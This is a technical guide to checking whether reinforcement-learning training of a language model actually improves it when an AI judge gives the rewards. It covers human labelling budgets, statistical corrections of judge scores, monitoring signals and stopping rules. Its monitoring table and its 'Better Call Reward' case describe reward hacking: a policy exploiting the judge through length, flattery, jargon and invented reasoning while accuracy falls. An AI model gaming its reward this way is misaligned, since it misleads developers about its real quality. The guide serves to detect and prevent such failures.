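To find out whether a run improved the model or only its scores, a developer needs labels that weren't used in training. These labels are judgements of the policy's answers, made by people or by a program that has the correct answers. A program can check every checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with little effort, as in Zhou's hidden check on mathematics problems. Reports and advice need human readers, who must label each checkpoint separately because it writes different answers. Checking 400 answers from each of ten checkpoints would take 4,000 human judgements.

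The developer should also keep these labels away from the judge, because a judge will look better than it is when tested on examples it has already seen. Any labels used to improve the judge should come from a separate set, and a few can help a great deal. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), 16 human labels per topic raised program-based judges' agreement with people by 0.096 to 0.166, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels.

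### Dividing the labels among subjects

Suppose a developer labels 400 answers drawn at random from the expected use. A subject that makes up 2% of use receives about eight of them. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With eight labels and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes $0.25/0.05^2=100$ labels. The developer would need to label 5,000 randomly chosen examples to get 100 on this subject, but could instead draw 100 examples directly from the subject.

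Moving labels to a rare subject costs the overall estimate little. The table assumes an accuracy near 50% throughout.

| Use of 400 labels | Standard error on the subject | Standard error overall |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 18 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 from the subject, 300 from the rest | 5 points | 2.8 points |

To calculate overall accuracy, the developer must then weight each group's accuracy by its share of use. If the policy is right 40% of the time on the subject and 80% elsewhere, its overall accuracy is $0.02\times40+0.98\times80=79.2\%$. Counting correct answers among the 400 without weighting would give 70%. Ten rare subjects would need 1,000 labels, so the developer should choose those where errors do the most harm or where the model did poorly in earlier tests.

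Testing the starting policy and the trained one on the same questions makes changes easier to detect. Suppose that, on 100 questions, training corrects 13 answers and spoils 8. The gain is 5 points with a standard error of 4.6, compared with about 7 if each policy were tested on a separate set of 100 questions. Even the paired result is too uncertain to show an improvement. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that pairing reduced the variance in nearly all its comparisons of machine-translation systems.

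On a fixed budget, it is often better to have experts label more answers than to collect more opinions on each one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a proof of this for large budgets and certain kinds of comparison. A second opinion on a small sample of answers is still useful for measuring how much the experts disagree.

### Correcting the judge's scores with a few labels

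People can check a few hundred answers, while a judge can score many thousands. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine the two that gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions. In a version of the estimator with an adjustable weight, the policy's accuracy is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde s_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde s_i\right)$$

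People and the judge both check $n$ answers, and the judge alone checks another $N$. The score $s_i$ is 1 if people find answer $i$ correct and 0 if they don't, and $\tilde s_i$ is the judge's verdict on the same scale. The expression in brackets compares how often the judge accepts answers in the two groups. A judge that is too generous is equally generous to both groups on average, so its bias cancels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's verdicts count.

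For example, suppose people check 200 answers and find 100 correct. The judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones, which is 60% of the sample, and it accepts 63% of 10,000 further answers. The labelled sample therefore seems to have been slightly harder than the rest. The best weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}=\frac{0.15}{1.02\times0.24}\approx0.61$$

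and the estimate is $50+0.61\times(63-60)\approx51.8\%$. The judge's own figure of 63% would have been 11 points higher. The standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 from the 200 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 316 labels.

Gao and colleagues use the same method to compare two systems, replacing each score with the difference between the systems' scores on one input. A developer can use it to compare the trained policy with its starting point. The researchers also tested confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model. These intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Adding human labels brought coverage close to 95%. With few labels, the usual significance test can report differences that don't exist, so the researchers recommend a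 permutation test. This test repeatedly flips the signs of the paired differences at random to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers being judged, or of the answers in each subject if the developer applies the correction by subject. They must also come from the same checkpoint. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not hold for another, and training against a judge makes that failure especially likely.

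Zhou's experiment shows how badly an old correction can fail. Suppose a developer estimates the judge's error rates once and then solves the formula for its acceptance rate, $a=pt+(1-p)f$, for accuracy:

$$\hat p=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind. The formula gives an accuracy of 92% when applied to the error rates of Zhou's judge from before training and its acceptance rate afterwards, but the true accuracy was 20%.

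The formula is also sensitive to error when $t$ and $f$ are close, because it divides by their difference. If they differ by 10 points, a 1-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimated accuracy. A judge's error rates often vary by subject, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that estimates them separately for different groups of answers.

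### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can do better than multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many answers the judge scores. In the example above, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so even an unlimited number of verdicts would make the 200 labels worth only 320.

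Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the policy. Let $b$ be the policy's accuracy and $A$ the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right. If $0.5\le A\le b$, then $\rho^2\le0.5$ and $\tau\le2$, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose the policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is right about 900 of those 1,000 answers. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. This gives $\rho^2=0.44$, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, each label is worth only 1.25. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time but saves no labels, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a saving.

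The theorem assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that the developer draws the labelled answers at random, and that the method uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from two to four.

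The theorem does not apply when the policy is right less than half the time, which is common on subjects with little training data. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would make each human label as informative as three labels without the judge. But a judge with little training on the subject might accept 70% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, which would reduce the number of labels needed by less than 1%. The developer should expect to rely almost entirely on human labels for such subjects.

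In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger gains are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Splitting the questions by subject could also help, since a judge that is weaker overall may still be better than the model it judges on some subjects. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models on MMLU, the gain stayed below two on each of the 57 subjects.

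Later work uses the same relationship and reports savings of similar size. Gao and colleagues show that when researchers compare two systems, the share of human labels saved roughly equals the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without automatic scores.

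### Choosing which cases people check

Choosing which questions to label carefully can save some labels without relying on the judge's verdicts. Neyman allocation assigns labels to each group of questions in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and the policy gets 95% of them right, while the other 20% are hard and it gets half of them right. Of 100 labels, about 64 should go to the easy questions and 36 to the hard ones. The hard questions get more than their 20% share because their scores vary more.

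The developer doesn't know these accuracies in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate the variation with a smaller model. They have it answer each question ten times, then divide the questions into five groups by how much its answers disagree. They label a random sample of questions from each group, taking more from the groups that look uncertain, and weight the results by group size. The table shows how many labels they needed to match the precision of random sampling.

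| Benchmark | Random sampling | Chosen by group | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can compare, and the researchers did not test open-ended tasks. The method still assigns some labels to questions that the small model always answers the same way, which matters because that answer may be wrong.

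Developers may instead want people to correct the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong. Some of the cases on which the judge is least certain are questions on which experts disagree, and more labels won't settle those. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty due to such disagreement from uncertainty that more labels could reduce. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and sent a tenth of the pairs for further labels. Choosing pairs by their reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so a developer can start with that simpler rule.

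The judge's stated confidence did not help in choosing. Lail gave GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of weighted dice in varying detail and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but only 15 when it had a detailed description and its predictions were almost perfect.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four ways of choosing examples for people or models to label when training hate-speech detectors for TikTok, and none reliably beat random sampling. A developer should therefore reserve part of every labelling budget for randomly chosen examples. Cases chosen because they look doubtful can't show how accurate the policy is overall, unless the developer knows each case's chance of selection and weights the cases accordingly.

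### What to track during a run

At each evaluation, the developer should record six measurements for every important subject:

- the average reward
- the checked accuracy
- the judge's false-positive rate
- the average answer length
- the diversity of answers, such as the number of different final answers or methods among 16 samples
- pass@k for one attempt and for many

Estimating the false-positive rate precisely requires enough wrong answers. If the policy answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the 50 wrong answers give a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. If it answers 90 correctly, the 10 wrong answers give a standard error of up to 16 points.

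| Pattern | Likely failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and false-positive rate rise, but accuracy doesn't | The policy is exploiting the judge | Stop, read the highest-scoring answers and change the judge |
| Reward and length rise, but accuracy doesn't | The judge prefers long answers | Train on pairs of similar length |
| Reward rises on one subject while accuracy there falls | The judge knows too little about it | Supply references or sources, or remove the subject from training |
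| Accuracy falls only on subjects without training prompts | The prompts don't cover the intended use | Add prompts on those subjects |
| Accuracy rises at one attempt but falls at many, and diversity falls | Sharpening or overtraining | Return to an earlier checkpoint and vary the prompts |
| Answers agree more often and unrelated questions get the same final answer | Collapse under a consistency reward | Stop and add rewards that a program can check |
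| Neither reward nor accuracy changes | The samples contain nothing better to reward, or the judge can't recognise it | Sample more answers, use easier questions or test the judge again |

A single change is weak evidence because, with 20 subjects and 95% confidence intervals, about one will show a significant change by chance at each evaluation. Several signs can also appear together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes long-windedness, flattery and invented reasoning as strategies that add to one another. It also reports that the gap between the reward and true quality grows as optimisation continues, with a similar decline under DPO.

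*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports this pattern in a model trained on legal reasoning. Early in the run, the researchers checked the model's answers to 84 held-out questions.

| Training step | Reward | Checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a limit on that distance would probably have given no warning. The run continued to step 476. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only four right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

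### When to stop

A stopping rule has to react to a real decline without ending a good run because of noise. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run after a set number of consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. In a simulator, it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. That rate depends on how the simulator models noise, so it may differ in real training.

If a policy's accuracy isn't changing, three evaluations are equally likely to come out in any of six orders, and only one of those orders shows two declines in a row. Two consecutive declines therefore occur by chance one time in six, and three occur one time in 24. The longer the run, the more likely a false alarm becomes. But stopping loses little when accuracy isn't changing, and consecutive declines are less likely when it is improving.

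The following rule also protects rare subjects.

1. Before training, measure the starting policy on a monitoring set, overall and by subject. For each important subject, decide the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable.

2. Evaluate at regular intervals, always on the same questions, and save each checkpoint.

3. Stop if accuracy falls twice in a row while the reward rises. Stop too if the loss on an important subject exceeds its limit and is more than twice its standard error, or if accuracy hasn't reached a new high in five evaluations.

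4. Return to the checkpoint with the highest accuracy among those that stay within the limit for every subject. If none is better than the starting policy, keep the starting policy.

5. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting policy on a final set of labels that had no influence on the choice.

Two declines are enough in step 3 because stopping too early does less harm than continuing too long. A developer who stops too early can resume from the saved checkpoint, but continuing too long wastes computation and can leave the policy producing fewer correct answers to learn from. In *Better Call Reward*, this rule would have stopped the run at step 45. The fall from 50% to 33% was more than twice its standard error, so it was unlikely to be noise. For training on majority votes, the Model Collapse Step cannot replace this rule, because accuracy can fall long before that point.

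The final set is necessary because picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest score will be almost 4 points too high on average.

On open-ended tasks, people can't check every checkpoint. A stronger judge from another model family can score each one, while people label 400 answers from the starting policy, 400 when a warning sign appears and 400 from the checkpoint the developer intends to keep. That takes 1,200 labels instead of 4,000. The stronger judge may miss what the training judge misses, so people should label at least one round of answers during the run even if no warning sign appears.

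If training resumes with the same judge after a stop, the decline will probably recur. The developer can use the human labels from the monitoring set to correct the judge, but must then collect a new set for monitoring. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence, but that each round helps less than the last.
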